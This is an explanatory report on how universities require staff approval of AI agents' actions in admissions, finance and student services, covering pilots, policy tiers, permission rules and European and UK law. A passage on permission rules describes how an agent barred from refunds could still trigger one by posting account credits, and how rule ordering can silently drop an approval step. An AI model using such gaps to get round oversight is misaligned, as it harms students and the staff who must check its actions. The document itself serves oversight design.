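# Human approval of AI agents' actions in university administration: design, failures and evidence

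## AI agents and approval steps in university offices

An AI agent is a system built on a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) that carries out multi-step tasks by acting in other software. In a university office, this software usually includes a student information system, which holds the official record of enrolment and grades; a learning management system, where courses run online; a customer relationship management (CRM) system, which logs contact with students; and the finance office's software for paying and collecting money. An action is a single operation the agent performs in one of these systems, such as changing a record or sending an email. Universities began trying agents in administrative offices around 2025, and most of those that publicly describe their AI systems promise that a person still makes the important decisions.

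An approval step, also called an approval gate, is a point where an AI agent stops until a member of staff, the reviewer, approves, edits or rejects what it proposes. The step can fail while appearing to work, because a reviewer who approves everything unread leaves much the same record of clicks as one who checks. Approving without examining is called rubber-stamping.

### What an agent adds to a chatbot

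Suppose a student writes to the registrar that she is leaving at the end of the month to look after a parent, and asks what will happen to her grant. A chatbot answers her question and does nothing more. Older workflow software cannot use the letter, because it needs a form with a withdrawal code in the right field before it can run a prewritten sequence of steps. An agent can work out from the letter that she is withdrawing, look up her enrolment and aid, and carry out the withdrawal, choosing each step based on the result of the last.

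The University of Arizona's *How the U of A is Pioneering Agentic AI* makes the same distinction between chatbots and agents. A chatbot writes an answer and stops, while an agent can pull up a record, update a status and confirm that the change went through. OpenAI, which markets agents to universities, uses the example of a financial aid appeal to contrast telling a student how to appeal with retrieving the policy and working out what is missing.

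The line between AI agents and workflow software is less clear than vendors tend to admit. The University of Nevada, Las Vegas automatically generates aid offers for new and continuing students, and its *Student Financial Aid Platform Update* lists loan processing and the release of funds as later phases. Rule-based software can do all of this without a language model, so software that changes student records and moves money is not new. But a faulty rule produces the same error every time, and a programmer can find and fix it, whereas an agent may misread one letter and handle the next forty correctly. Testing the system once and trusting it afterwards is therefore a much weaker safeguard for agents, which is a large part of why universities have a person approve their actions.

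The harm a misreading can do depends on whether the system has write access, meaning permission to change records as well as read them. In New America's *FAFSA and Student Loan Help Is No Place for AI*, a former UCLA financial aid worker describes asking ChatGPT about Pell Grants, the main federal grant for low-income students. The answer relied on an eligibility measure that the government had dropped two years earlier. It came from an older model, so it doesn't show how often current ones err. A student who reads such an answer in a chat window is misinformed and may call the office, but the aid record stays correct. If the same system had write access to that record, it would use the obsolete measure to set an award, even if nobody believed the wrong answer. Other software would then use that award to compute a bill or refund.

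### Before, during and after the action

An approval step comes before the action, so a reviewer who spots an error, such as a refund going to the wrong account, prevents it. In monitoring, a person watches the agent work and can halt it, which limits how far a mistake runs but may come too late for the first few actions. In an audit, someone reviews completed actions, or a sample of them, to repair damage and look for patterns. Universities use the phrase "human in the loop" loosely to cover all three.

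At Golden West College in California, the final check comes after students have enrolled. Software there flags applications that look like attempts to steal financial aid, work that used to take staff 20 to 30 hours a week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI is scoring college essays and conducting interviews*. Faculty then report students who never respond or turn up. This can catch a fake student the software missed, but only after that student has taken a place in the class.

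In a mixed arrangement, the software handles routine cases and passes the rest to a person. Austin Community College and its vendor imaginX presented one in October 2026 at a session of EDUCAUSE, the association for university technology staff. EDUCAUSE's *From AI Chaos to Human-in-the-Loop Operations* (2026) describes automation of repeatable student-support work, with human review and escalation "where risk, equity, and policy matter"; the abstract gives no results. The effectiveness of human review depends largely on what triggers the hand-over. If every refund stops for a person, someone has a chance to catch a wrong one, but if the system hands over only the cases it scores as doubtful, nobody reviews the mistakes it makes with high confidence.

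### The Arizona pilot

The most detailed public account of an agent in a university office comes from Arizona Online, the University of Arizona's online degree programme. Each of its student success coaches looks after about 1,200 students, and before the pilot they often had to gather a student's information by hand from separate systems. In early 2025 the university started working with Risely AI, a startup founded that year, to connect three of these systems: Brightspace (the learning management system), UAccess (enrolment data) and Trellis (the CRM). The agent reads from all three but can write only to Trellis, so it cannot drop a student from a course or change a grade, even if it misreads a file.

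The software compares student records with triggers the university has configured, such as a falling grade average, a poor early progress report or a hold on enrolment, and flags students who meet them to a coach. The coach opens a briefing page with the student's history from the connected systems, has the software draft an email, edits the draft and sends it through Outlook. The software then records the contact in Trellis on its own. It can also transcribe a meeting with a student and turn it into notes and action items.

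The email needs approval but the log entry does not, which seems a sensible way to save effort when the entry only records that an email was sent. Meeting notes are riskier, because if a misheard sentence ends up in the student's history, it may carry over into later drafts. The university's account does not cover whether a coach has to confirm the notes before the system stores them.

The University of Arizona reports a 32-fold increase in what it calls outreach productivity. *Using AI to Expand Proactive Student Success Outreach* (2026), a case study from UPCEA, an association for online and continuing education, gives the raw counts. The team sent nearly 5,000 personalised emails in a seven-week pilot, against roughly 400 in a year beforehand. The totals differ by a factor of about 12.5, and the weekly rates, about 714 emails against fewer than 8, by a factor of about 93. The increase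 is large either way, but neither ratio matches the reported 32. A ratio of 32 would fit if the earlier 400 emails had gone out over some 18 weeks, roughly a semester, but that is a guess, and neither account explains how the figure was calculated.

The increase is also only in emails. The university says response rates rose too, but it is waiting for fall 2026 retention and re-enrolment figures to learn whether more students stayed. Neither account reports how many drafts the coaches changed or refused, how long they spent on each, or how many contained errors, so readers cannot tell whether the approval step did anything to the messages. The step also served to reassure staff, which it can do without catching any mistakes. UPCEA reports that their main worry was that AI would replace them, and that leaders responded by stressing that coaches would continue to review, edit and approve every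 message.

Still, Arizona chose favourable conditions for human approval. The coach who approves the email also sends it, has the student's history open on the screen, and will have to deal with the student's reply if the message is wrong. The restriction seems to be the university's choice rather than a limit of the product, since Risely says its software sends personalised outreach and follow-ups, and has announced plans for an "AI Registrar". Arizona is also working with Risely on case management for its registrar, financial aid office and bursar, who handles student accounts. Reviewers in those offices could well be approving changes to the records of students they have never dealt with.

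### Admissions offices: mostly reading and scoring

Arizona may be further along than most. *AI Agents in Education* (Sourwine, 2026) quotes Nicole Engelbert, who runs product strategy for student systems at Oracle, as saying that "we are in the earliest days." She advises suspicion of anyone who claims the practice is pervasive, even though her company sells to this market. GovTech, the trade outlet that published the article, describes agents at universities as being in a trial phase. Most of the tools that admissions offices have announced read documents and return a score or a summary, rather than take actions themselves.

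In November 2026, Syracuse University announced that generative AI would "conduct the first review" of applicants' transcripts. According to Higher Ed Dive, the software converts grades to a uniform scale, gathers information about the applicant's high school and drafts a short summary for the application. Admissions readers can also ask it questions about the file. Staff still review every application and make every decision. Syracuse tested the process on past applications with the personal information removed, but Higher Ed Dive does not report an error rate from that test.

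A mistake in the summary has no effect until somebody relies on it. For example, if the software converts a Scottish or Indian grading scale wrongly, the applicant suffers only if the reader trusts the converted figure over the transcript. This makes Syracuse's system safer than an agent that could reject applicants. It also means that nobody has to approve the summary itself, because the reader approves a decision about the applicant with the summary already attached.

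The Georgia Institute of Technology is a more borderline case. It announced in September that AI would help at several "pain points" in admissions, including the review of transcripts and transfer credits, and that the credit work now takes a fraction of the time. The Los Angeles Times describes a tool that removes the need for staff to type each course from a transfer student's college transcript into a database. The university hopes to extend it to all high school transcripts, and has been testing another tool to find students who may be eligible for Pell Grants without realising it. The transcript tool creates database records, and a wrong entry can delay a transfer student by a semester. Georgia Tech states that people make the admissions decisions, but the press accounts do not specify whether a person checks each course entry.

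The University of Pennsylvania's admissions page *Integrity and AI Use in the Admissions Process*, which The Daily Pennsylvanian (2026) covered in August, lists four uses of AI that it classes as administrative: confirming that an application is complete and accurate, interpreting transcripts and grading scales consistently, conducting a preliminary credit review for transfer applicants, and processing incoming documents. For each use, a member of staff "reviews and confirms the outcome before it affects your file". The page thus explicitly requires approval before the action, with no exceptions for easy cases. It does not include how many outcomes each member of staff confirms or how often they disagree with one.

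Other universities have scoring systems, such as the AI reader that Virginia Tech (2025) pairs with human essay readers. Scores can lose value even when the software works as designed. The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill stopped automatically rating the writing quality of application essays because so many applicants now write with AI that the ratings had become less useful, according to a student newspaper report cited in CNN's *As students rely on AI in college applications* (2026). The University of Michigan, Rice University and the University of Georgia told a conference in 2026 that they do not use AI to review applications.

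The word "agent" in an announcement is a poor guide to what the software can do without human approval. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute launched a "financial aid agent" in January 2026. According to a case study by its vendor, CollegeVine (2026), the agent runs email campaigns and answers basic questions after hours, and it served 333 people in February. Sending an email is an action that can't be undone, but it is much less serious than changing a student's aid. Roosevelt University's planned agent is a help desk for incoming questions, according to a second CollegeVine case study (2026). SiliconANGLE's *DeVry University reimagines higher education with AI-driven personalization* (2025) describes agents that offer guidance and academic help. A better test is which systems the software has write access to, and what it can do there before a person looks.

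### Finance and financial aid

The closest example to a documented finance deployment is at the University of Missouri, and the account comes from Oracle, which sold the technology. *University of Missouri Cuts Invoice Processing Time 80% with OCI GenAI-Powered Automation* describes language models that extract the details of an invoice and match them against the purchase order and the receipt. Data that the system scores as high-confidence goes to a database for final validation, while staff concentrate on the exceptions. Oracle does not call this an agent, but by its description the technology acts in finance systems with little human involvement, unlike several products that are called agents. The 80% cut in processing time is Oracle's own figure, with no independent check, and it measures only speed. The number of wrong matches scored as high-confidence would be more useful to know.

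Financial aid offices have done less with AI. Smith (2026), an aid administrator, writes in *Designing AI Systems for Financial Aid* that systematic use of AI in these offices remains "exceedingly rare", mainly because of concern over sensitive data and regulation. He adds that the national association of aid administrators had issued no guidance on using AI with aid data as of June 2026. Smith favors wider use. One of his proposals is to have a language model extract figures from the forms that verify a student's federal aid application and feed them into the automated uploads that offices already run, which would indirectly give the model write access.

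No university seems to have published an account of an AI agent that changes students' aid records or issues their refunds. Some may be using one without publicizing it, and Arizona's projects may produce one. For now, any estimate of how well an approval step would work for these tasks has to rely on evidence from other sectors and on arithmetic.

### An invented office: the withdrawal example

This example uses made-up figures for an imaginary university office where an agent handles student withdrawals. The agent receives 400 cases a week and performs five actions in each: it cancels the enrolment, recalculates the student's aid, issues any refund, updates the student record and emails the student. That comes to 2,000 actions a week. In eight cases a week, one action is seriously wrong, such as a refund of $4,100 to a student who was owed $1,400, or an email that sends one student's financial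 details to another. Two reviewers each have 30 hours a week for checking.

Eight wrong actions in 2,000 is an error rate of 0.4%. Universities have not published comparable figures, so real agents might do better or much worse. If the office sends every action to a person, the reviewers' 60 hours allow 108 seconds per action, or nine minutes per case, with no time set aside for opening files, phoning students or taking breaks. Each reviewer would decide on 1,000 actions a week, and only about four of them, fewer than one per working day, should be stopped, so a reviewer who approved everything unread would be right 99.6% of the time.

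The right measure of reviewers in this office is therefore the catch rate, the share of wrong proposals they stop, and not accuracy. If the two reviewers stop six of the eight seriously wrong proposals in a week, their catch rate is 75%, and two wrong actions a week still go through, or about a hundred a year.

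## How universities decide which actions need sign-off

In the withdrawal example, the two reviewers have 108 seconds per action because the office sends them all 2,000 actions a week. If it sent only the 400 refunds, they would have nine minutes for each. The number of actions the office sends therefore largely determines how carefully the reviewers can check each one. By autumn 2026, several universities had published rules or advice on which actions need approval. They mostly agree that messages to outsiders, spending, deletions and changes to official records are risky, but they disagree on whether a person has to approve every such action and who that person should be.

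### Approval for every action, or only for some

The University of Missouri System has the broadest rule. Its *Responsible Use of AI Tools*, from May 2026, requires a person to review any action that an AI tool suggests before the tool carries it out. Staff must also leave agentic features off until the institution approves them. It is unclear how this applies to the University of Missouri's invoice software, since the vendor says staff who use it concentrate on the exceptions. The rule may mainly concern tools that staff adopt on their own, because its examples are products like ChatGPT and Copilot.

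Stanford University's *Know Your Risks* lists the kinds of action that need human approval: external communications, permission changes, publishing, spending, deletions, deployments (putting software into live use) and updates to a system of record (a database the university treats as authoritative). Stanford's *Responsible Agentic AI* has a similar list of actions that staff should confirm first, but it omits updates to systems of record. An office that relied only on the second page could let an agent change enrolments without staff confirmation.

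The University of Vermont's *Agentic AI Guidance* nearly matches the longer of these lists. It requires human oversight of data changes, external communications, financial or operational actions and system changes, and it advises staff to approve important actions before they occur. The university's *Agentic AI Dos and Do Nots* also requires staff to supervise any agent whose output could affect a person. "Oversight" and "supervise" are looser terms than "approve", and someone who only watched the agent work could claim to have met both requirements. Vermont marks the two pages as early releases, last updated on 31 August 2026, so the wording may well change.

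Missouri requires approval for every action, while Stanford and Vermont require it only for risky ones. On a strict reading, though, all three universities would have a person review all 2,000 of the withdrawal agent's actions each week. Three of its five actions change official records, the refund is spending, and the email is an external communication because Stanford counts students among the outside parties. Requiring approval only for risky actions reduces the review work when an agent mostly reads and drafts, but not when its whole job is changing records.

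### Approving the agent instead of the action

Other universities concentrate on whether an agent may run at all. The University of St. Thomas' *University Artificial Intelligence (AI) Tiers* (2026) sorts tools into four tiers:

- Tier 1 tools answer questions and have no authority to act.
- Tier 2 tools sit inside existing university software and make recommendations, with human approval and limited automation.
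- Tier 3 tools carry out workflows in other systems. A person approves some of their actions, and the tools take others alone.
- Tier 4 tools coordinate work across several university systems with little or no human intervention, and they need an executive review.

Each tier also has a "human approval level" from 0 to 4, a confusing name because software at level 4 acts without approval. At that level, executives in effect approve the deployment once and nobody approves the individual actions. The withdrawal agent could fall into tier 3 or tier 4. It works across several systems, which points to tier 4, but if a person approved every action it would operate at level 2, which belongs to tiers 2 and 3. The University of St. Thomas expects tools to move between tiers as staff switch on new functions, so it classifies them by what they can do as well as by product name.

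The University of Kansas' *AI Agents*, last updated in June 2026, bars staff from letting agents control active sessions in critical systems, including clinical, HR, finance and research systems. A unit that wants to automate admissions, advising, grading or finance should first go through a documented review by the university's IT, security or compliance staff. Once an agent is running, staff should watch it closely and stop it if it starts making unintended changes. The page warns that an agent can change a grade or send a wrong message "often before you can intervene".

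The University of Colorado's *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) is a binding rule that took effect on 24 August and does not mention agents. It requires a review before deployment if a tool handles university data, connects to university systems or would "significantly shape decisions affecting individuals". Each Colorado campus defines its own oversight requirements. Under the University of Minnesota's guidance, *Artificial Intelligence*, the information security team reviews the use case whenever a vendor has access to university data. It reviews the product again when the vendor changes it, including when a new model version arrives. The second review matters for agents because a new model may misread letters that the old one handled correctly.

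The University of Guelph's *Artificial Intelligence Acceptable Use Guideline* (2026), approved on 23 June, has separate guidance on agents and a table of permitted and unauthorised uses. Guelph plans to extend both as new uses appear. Staff can look up a use in a table more easily than they can apply a set of criteria, but one use can include very different actions. "Processing withdrawals", for example, covers both adding a note to a file and making a payment of several thousand dollars.

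A deployment review and an approval step catch different problems. The review can establish that an agent should not have write access to the aid system, which someone approving one refund at a time would probably never consider. But like any one-off test, the review cannot catch errors the agent makes later, such as misreading a letter.

### Who signs off

At the University of Vermont, the person whose account an AI agent uses is responsible for everything it does. This rule works well for an assistant on one employee's computer, where that employee gave the instruction and can tell whether the result is what they wanted, but less well for an agent that an office shares, which usually runs under its own account.

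Under Stanford University's *AI Security Framework (AISF)*, an agent that serves a department must have its own identity, separate from any employee's, and a service or business owner who answers for it. The owner is not necessarily the reviewer, and Stanford recommends that each team name both, along with a route for escalating problems. Low-risk and moderate-risk systems built on approved tools can go live once the person deploying them completes a checklist. High-risk systems also need an assessment by the privacy and information security offices. The withdrawal agent would need this assessment because the high-risk tier includes systems that take actions affecting administrative data, which includes student records. Stanford describes the framework as neither a policy nor a mandate.

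The guidance from Stanford, Vermont and Missouri does not limit how many actions one person may approve in an hour or specify what the reviewer must know about the case. An office could therefore comply fully with any of it even if its reviewer had 20 seconds per refund and had never worked in financial aid.

### Five criteria for sorting actions

The most common test is probably whether someone can undo the action. Stanford University lists the ability to take irreversible or hard-to-reverse actions as one feature of its High tier. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and other national cybersecurity agencies, advises organisations to put reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency, according to Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*. It also advises them to keep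 human approval for high-impact actions, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*.

An action that the software can reverse may still have lasting effects. A registrar can easily reinstate a cancelled enrolment, but another student may have taken the seat in the meantime. Someone also has to notice the mistake, and students are more likely to report receiving $1,000 too little than $1,000 too much. A university deciding whether an action needs sign-off therefore has to consider whether staff are likely to find an error while they can still repair it.

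Another criterion is the effect on a person's rights, such as a place at the university, an aid award or continued enrolment. Stanford University puts admissions screening and financial aid decisions in its High tier for any system that touches administrative data. Virginia Tech's *Admin & Operations* requires staff to consult a supervisor, procurement or IT security when AI-generated content will affect an individual. In some of these cases, there are also legal requirements for the person who decides. But clerical steps can determine rights too. In the United States, for example, the date on which a student withdraws determines how much federal aid the student has earned. An agent that enters the wrong date in the student record therefore changes the student's aid, even if it never touches a financial system.

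The amount of money seems the easiest criterion to apply, although Stanford and Vermont mention spending and financial actions without setting a threshold. Most offices will want one, because checking a $15 refund takes nearly as long as checking a $4,000 one. But software can only compare the threshold with the amount the agent proposes, and the loss depends on how far that amount is from the correct one. If the agent proposes a $100 refund to a student who is owed $2,800, a $500 threshold lets it through without review.

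A harmless action can become serious when an agent repeats it across many people. Stanford University warns that agents can make bulk edits and send mass emails, and it recommends starting with small batches. A wrong deadline in one email affects one student, who may well query it, but in a message to 6,000 students it could cause several hundred to miss a payment. Reviewing the template once takes very little time per student, so approval is especially worthwhile here, provided that the agent can't change the text afterwards.

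Data sensitivity is the criterion with the longest history in university IT, and offices already have categories for it. The University of Guelph ties its AI rules to its existing data classification, and its *Provisional Recommendations for the Use of Generative AI* treat student work that could identify a student as personal information under Ontario law. However, sensitivity is a weak criterion for sorting actions inside a student office, because nearly every record there is sensitive. Where the data will go is a more useful criterion. An agent that copies a grade from one protected system to another exposes it to few new people, whereas an agent that emails it to the wrong address exposes it to a stranger. An approval step also does nothing about data that the agent has read but not acted on, and the remedy for that is to restrict what the agent can read.

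The *Security Autonomy Matrix* uses only two questions to set an agent's independence for each kind of action, namely what a mistake would cost and whether someone can undo it. Two questions are easier to apply consistently than five. But staff may come to read "cost" as money, because an office can count money, and give little weight to the effect on someone's place at the university or their privacy.

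### Deny, allow and ask rules

An office puts these decisions into practice through rules in the software that runs the agent. A deny rule blocks an action, an allow rule lets it run without approval, and an ask rule holds it until a person approves it. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe checking deny rules first, then allow rules, and sending all remaining actions to a person. This is a sensible default because actions that nobody foresaw when writing the rules will wait for approval. Huang and Zhou classify actions by reversibility and impact, and note that categories can be too coarse, which blocks safe actions, or too fine, which makes the classifier hard to maintain.

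The order in which the software checks the rules can change whether an action needs approval. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and stops at the first match. Docker's agent software checks deny, then allow, then ask. Suppose an office allows its agent to email students but adds a rule to ask before sending any email with an attachment. Claude Code's order would hold an email with an attachment for a person to approve, while Docker's would let it go out because the general permission matches first. An office that moved its rules from Claude Code to Docker's software could lose an approval step without noticing.

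According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code enforces such rules itself, outside the language model, so the model cannot override them. An instruction in the prompt, such as "never issue a refund without asking", only influences what the model tries to do. But a rule matches the form of a request, not its purpose, and Anthropic warns that a rule against a command may miss the same program when the agent calls it in a different way. A finance office could easily have the same problem. If the agent may not issue refunds but may post a credit to a student's account, and the finance system pays out credit balances every Friday, the agent can still cause a refund by posting a credit.

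Claude Code's built-in rules can match an exact value or a text pattern, but not a threshold such as "more than $500". A university that wanted such a limit would have to write its own check to run before the action.

The University of Vermont has started to apply this approach to Claude Code on staff computers. Its *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* explains that staff cannot override a deny rule the university sets centrally. Under its *Claude Code Managed Settings* (2026), staff can request exceptions to certain settings, and the IT department recommends denying access by default and allowing it case by case. The university had not yet deployed the settings at the end of August. The settings protect files and passwords on staff machines, not student records, but a registrar could use the same method. The agent would start with no write access, and the registrar would add allow and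 ask rules one action at a time.

### When a review is worth its cost

For actions where the main harm is financial, an office can estimate whether a review pays for itself. Let p be the chance that an action is seriously wrong, L the average loss if a wrong action goes through, d the catch rate and c the cost of one review. A review pays when

p × L × d > c

The overall error rate in the withdrawal example is 0.4%. If that rate also holds for refunds and a wrong refund costs the university $3,000 on average, the expected loss from an unreviewed refund is 0.004 × $3,000, or $12. At a staff cost of $40 an hour, a two-minute review costs $1.33. If reviewers catch 80% of wrong refunds, each review prevents an average loss of $9.60, about seven times its cost. If they catch only 13.6%, a figure from the evidence on repeated prompts discussed below, each review prevents an average loss of $1.63,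 which is 30 cents more than it costs.

At these values, review breaks even if reviewers catch about 11% of wrong refunds. An office that has never measured its catch rate cannot know whether its reviews save more than they cost. The size of the loss matters just as much. If a wrong refund cost only $400, even reviewers who caught 80% of them would prevent $1.28 in losses per review, slightly less than the review costs.

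L should be the loss that remains after staff have repaired what they can, so it is lower for actions that are easier to reverse. If the office usually recovers half of what it overpays, L falls to $1,500. At a catch rate of 13.6%, each review would then prevent an average loss of 82 cents, which is less than the review costs. The office would do better to improve the reviews or spend the time recovering overpayments.

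An office may not have time to review every action that passes the test. At two minutes each, reviewing all 2,000 actions would take about 67 hours a week, and the reviewers have 60, so the office should start with the actions where a minute of review prevents the largest loss. The 400 refunds would take a little over 13 hours, leaving nearly 47 for everything else.

The formula includes the reviewer's two minutes but not the four days a refund may wait in the queue, and a student who has just left university may need that money for rent. Delaying an enrolment cancellation past a billing deadline could cause the kind of loss that the review is supposed to prevent.

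It also leaves out wrongful rejections. If a reviewer wrongly rejects 1% of correct refunds, and each wrongful rejection costs $50 in staff time and complaints, this adds about 50 cents to the average cost of a review. That hardly matters at a catch rate of 80%, but at 13.6% it turns the 30-cent gain into a loss of about 20 cents, so a poor reviewer can be worse than none even without counting the delay.

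The most serious omission is harm that money does not measure. An office could put a dollar figure on a refused university place, but the result would depend almost entirely on the figure it chose, and the applicant would have no say in it. Averages are also a problem because a small loss to the university may be a disaster for the person concerned. The university can absorb a $3,000 refund error, but a student who receives $3,000 too little may not be able to pay next month's rent. It makes more sense to decide first which actions need a person's approval because they affect someone's rights, and to use the formula only for the rest.

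### Twelve actions, sorted

The table applies these criteria to twelve actions in an ordinary university office. "Deny" leaves the action to staff. The assignments are judgements, not any university's policy. Missouri's rule would change every "allow" to "ask", and Stanford's list would do the same for at least the reminder email.

| Office | Action | Setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | Draft a summary of an application | Allow | It changes no record, and the reader still has the original documents. |
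| Admissions | Email a reminder about missing documents, using a fixed template | Allow | Staff have approved the text, and a mistaken reminder does little harm. |
| Admissions | Enter transfer credits in the student record | Ask | A missing course can delay a student by a semester, and nobody may notice until registration. |
| Admissions | Refuse an applicant | Deny | The decision affects a person's prospects, and no sum of money makes up for a wrong one. |
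| Finance | Match an invoice to its purchase order and receipt when all three agree | Allow | No money moves yet, and staff can correct the match before payment. |
| Finance | Issue a refund to a student | Ask | Overpayments are hard to recover, and the expected loss exceeds the cost of a competent review. |
| Finance | Change the bank details of a student or supplier | Deny | One wrong or fraudulent change redirects every later payment, so staff should verify it with the person first. |
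| Finance | Place a hold on a student's account for unpaid fees | Ask | A hold can stop the student from registering, even if the debt is an error. |
| Student services | Log a sent email in the contact history | Allow | The entry repeats a known fact, and staff can correct it. |
| Student services | Cancel a student's enrolment | Ask | The student may lose a seat, aid or visa status before anyone reverses it. |
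| Student services | Recalculate aid after a withdrawal | Ask | The refund depends on the result, so an error here becomes a wrong payment. |
| Student services | Email a student about their own finances | Ask | Nobody can recall the message, and a wrong address discloses private data. |

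## What the law requires of the person who decides

University policies mostly require a person's approval without specifying what that person has to do. Data protection law in Europe requires more, and treats a decision as made by software alone if the person contributes nothing to it. In the United States, federal student aid rules focus on who may approve a payment and who may adjust an award. Unlike statutes, regulations and court judgments, guidance generally does not bind universities, but it shows how a regulator is likely to apply the law. Most of the detail about reviewers appears only in guidance.

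### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. The law firm TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22* summarises the three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has given explicit consent, or EU or national law allows it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, put their own case and contest the decision.

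Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If an admissions officer reads an applicant's file and refuses a place, the article does not apply, even if software recommended the refusal. But it does not define how much the officer has to do, so an organisation might hope to avoid it by having someone sign whatever the software produces.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. A woman identified as OQ brought the case after a bank refused her a loan. SCHUFA, a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts, argued that it had only produced a score and that the bank had made the decision. The court noted that a low score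 leads banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", according to *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* by the barristers' chambers Cloisters.

The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it, as the law firm Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains. The court sent the case back to a court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption applied, as the law firm Michalsons notes, and did not itself find SCHUFA's scoring unlawful.

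A university that buys applicant scores from a vendor could be in a similar position to the bank. If its staff refuse nearly everyone who scores below 40, the score may be the real decision, even though staff sign each refusal.

How the judgment applies is less clear when a university runs the agent itself. The university would control both the software and the reviewer, and a court would probably ask directly whether the reviewer's involvement was enough to stop the decision being solely automated. The catch rate would be more useful evidence than the approval rate, which would be weak evidence because even a perfect reviewer in the withdrawal example would approve nearly every action.

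### The UK test of meaningful human involvement

The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, but it has since replaced Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The change took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Leiu's *Automated decision-making* (2026).

The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using software to evaluate a person's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can settle particular cases by regulation, with Parliament's approval.

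Another part of the Act helps show what the word adds. For the intelligence services, a decision is entirely automated only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A process with an approve button would pass that test even if the reviewer never read the screen. Universities must meet the stricter test, under which an opportunity to intervene is probably not enough.

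The UK has relaxed some of its rules on automated decisions. The regulator describes the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (2026). Software can now make many significant decisions alone at a UK university if the university tells students about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Data protection law may therefore not require a person to approve an ordinary refund, but it does require a way to challenge the result.

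The rules are stricter for health data and other sensitive data. Suppose a student withdraws because of depression, and the university gives larger refunds for medical withdrawals. The refund decision relies partly on health data. Software may make this decision alone only if the student has explicitly consented to the processing, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is also necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. These stricter rules wouldn't apply to a student who leaves for a job, so an office can't tell from the type of action alone which rules it has to follow.

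A university whose reviewers approve an agent's decisions without properly checking them may be in a worse legal position than one that openly lets the agent decide. Its staff believe that a person makes the decisions, so they may never tell students that decisions are automated or offer a way to contest them. If the reviewers' involvement was not meaningful, the university owed students those safeguards, and it may also have broken the restriction on health data. A prudent university would offer the safeguards to every student, whether or not the office has an approval step.

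### What the UK regulator expects

The regulator is the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which was due to become the Information Commission on 30 September 2026 (ICO, 2026). Its publications still use the old initials. The ICO published its current draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March and plans to use it in preparing a statutory code of practice.

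Under the ICO's guidance chapter *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM*, the rules on automated decisions apply when a system makes a significant decision about a person without meaningful human involvement. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, whether involvement is meaningful depends on whether a person can really influence the decision before it is applied, and whether they have the authority, discretion and competence to change it. A token gesture or "rubber stamp" is not enough.

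On this reading, an audit the following month comes too late to turn an automated decision into a human one. A reviewer who has to persuade a manager before rejecting anything may lack the authority, and one who has never worked with aid rules may lack the competence. The Act sets no minimum review time, but a reviewer with 108 seconds per action could struggle to influence a calculation that takes ten minutes to follow. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

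The ICO has only begun to address agents. On 8 October 2026, it opened a call for evidence that also set out its current expectations. According to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), the ICO expects organisations to choose an agent's level of autonomy deliberately and to back it with permissions and approval thresholds proportionate to the risk. It mentions human approval of high-risk actions as an emerging approach, and suggests registering each agent to an owner and for a set purpose. It accepts that approval steps can add friction, but thinks this may be necessary for transparency. Malcolm (2026) writes in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* that the ICO will publish guidance informed by the responses in spring 2027. Until then, a UK university must work out for itself how the general test applies to an agent.

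### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use, and Annex III lists the high-risk uses. In education, these include deciding admissions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education a person can access, and detecting cheating in tests. A system can still be high-risk when a person makes the final decision, as with software that ranks applicants for human readers. The Act makes an exception to high-risk status for some narrow or preparatory tasks that pose no significant risk, but not for systems that profile people. A tool that only converts grades to a common scale might qualify, but one that scores applicants probably would not.

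Article 14 mainly concerns the company that develops the system. The company must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. It must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a tendency to rely automatically or too much on the system's output. This requirement is modest, because a reviewer can know about automation bias and still approve a wrong recommendation.

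Article 26 of the EU AI Act applies to the organisation that uses a high-risk system, which here would be the university. The university must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also tell applicants when it uses such a system to make, or help make, decisions about them. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, the Act generally requires two people to confirm the result separately, but it has no such rule for admissions.

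These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The law firm Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) mentions that EU bodies reached a political agreement in May to delay the Act's implementation. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amending law entered into force on 27 July and postpones the duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The postponement does not affect Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies.

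The AI Act may barely apply to the withdrawal agent, because processing a student's request to leave is neither admission nor assessment. How far it applies to the aid recalculation is less certain. Annex III also covers systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential public benefits, and it is unsettled whether aid at a public university is such a benefit.

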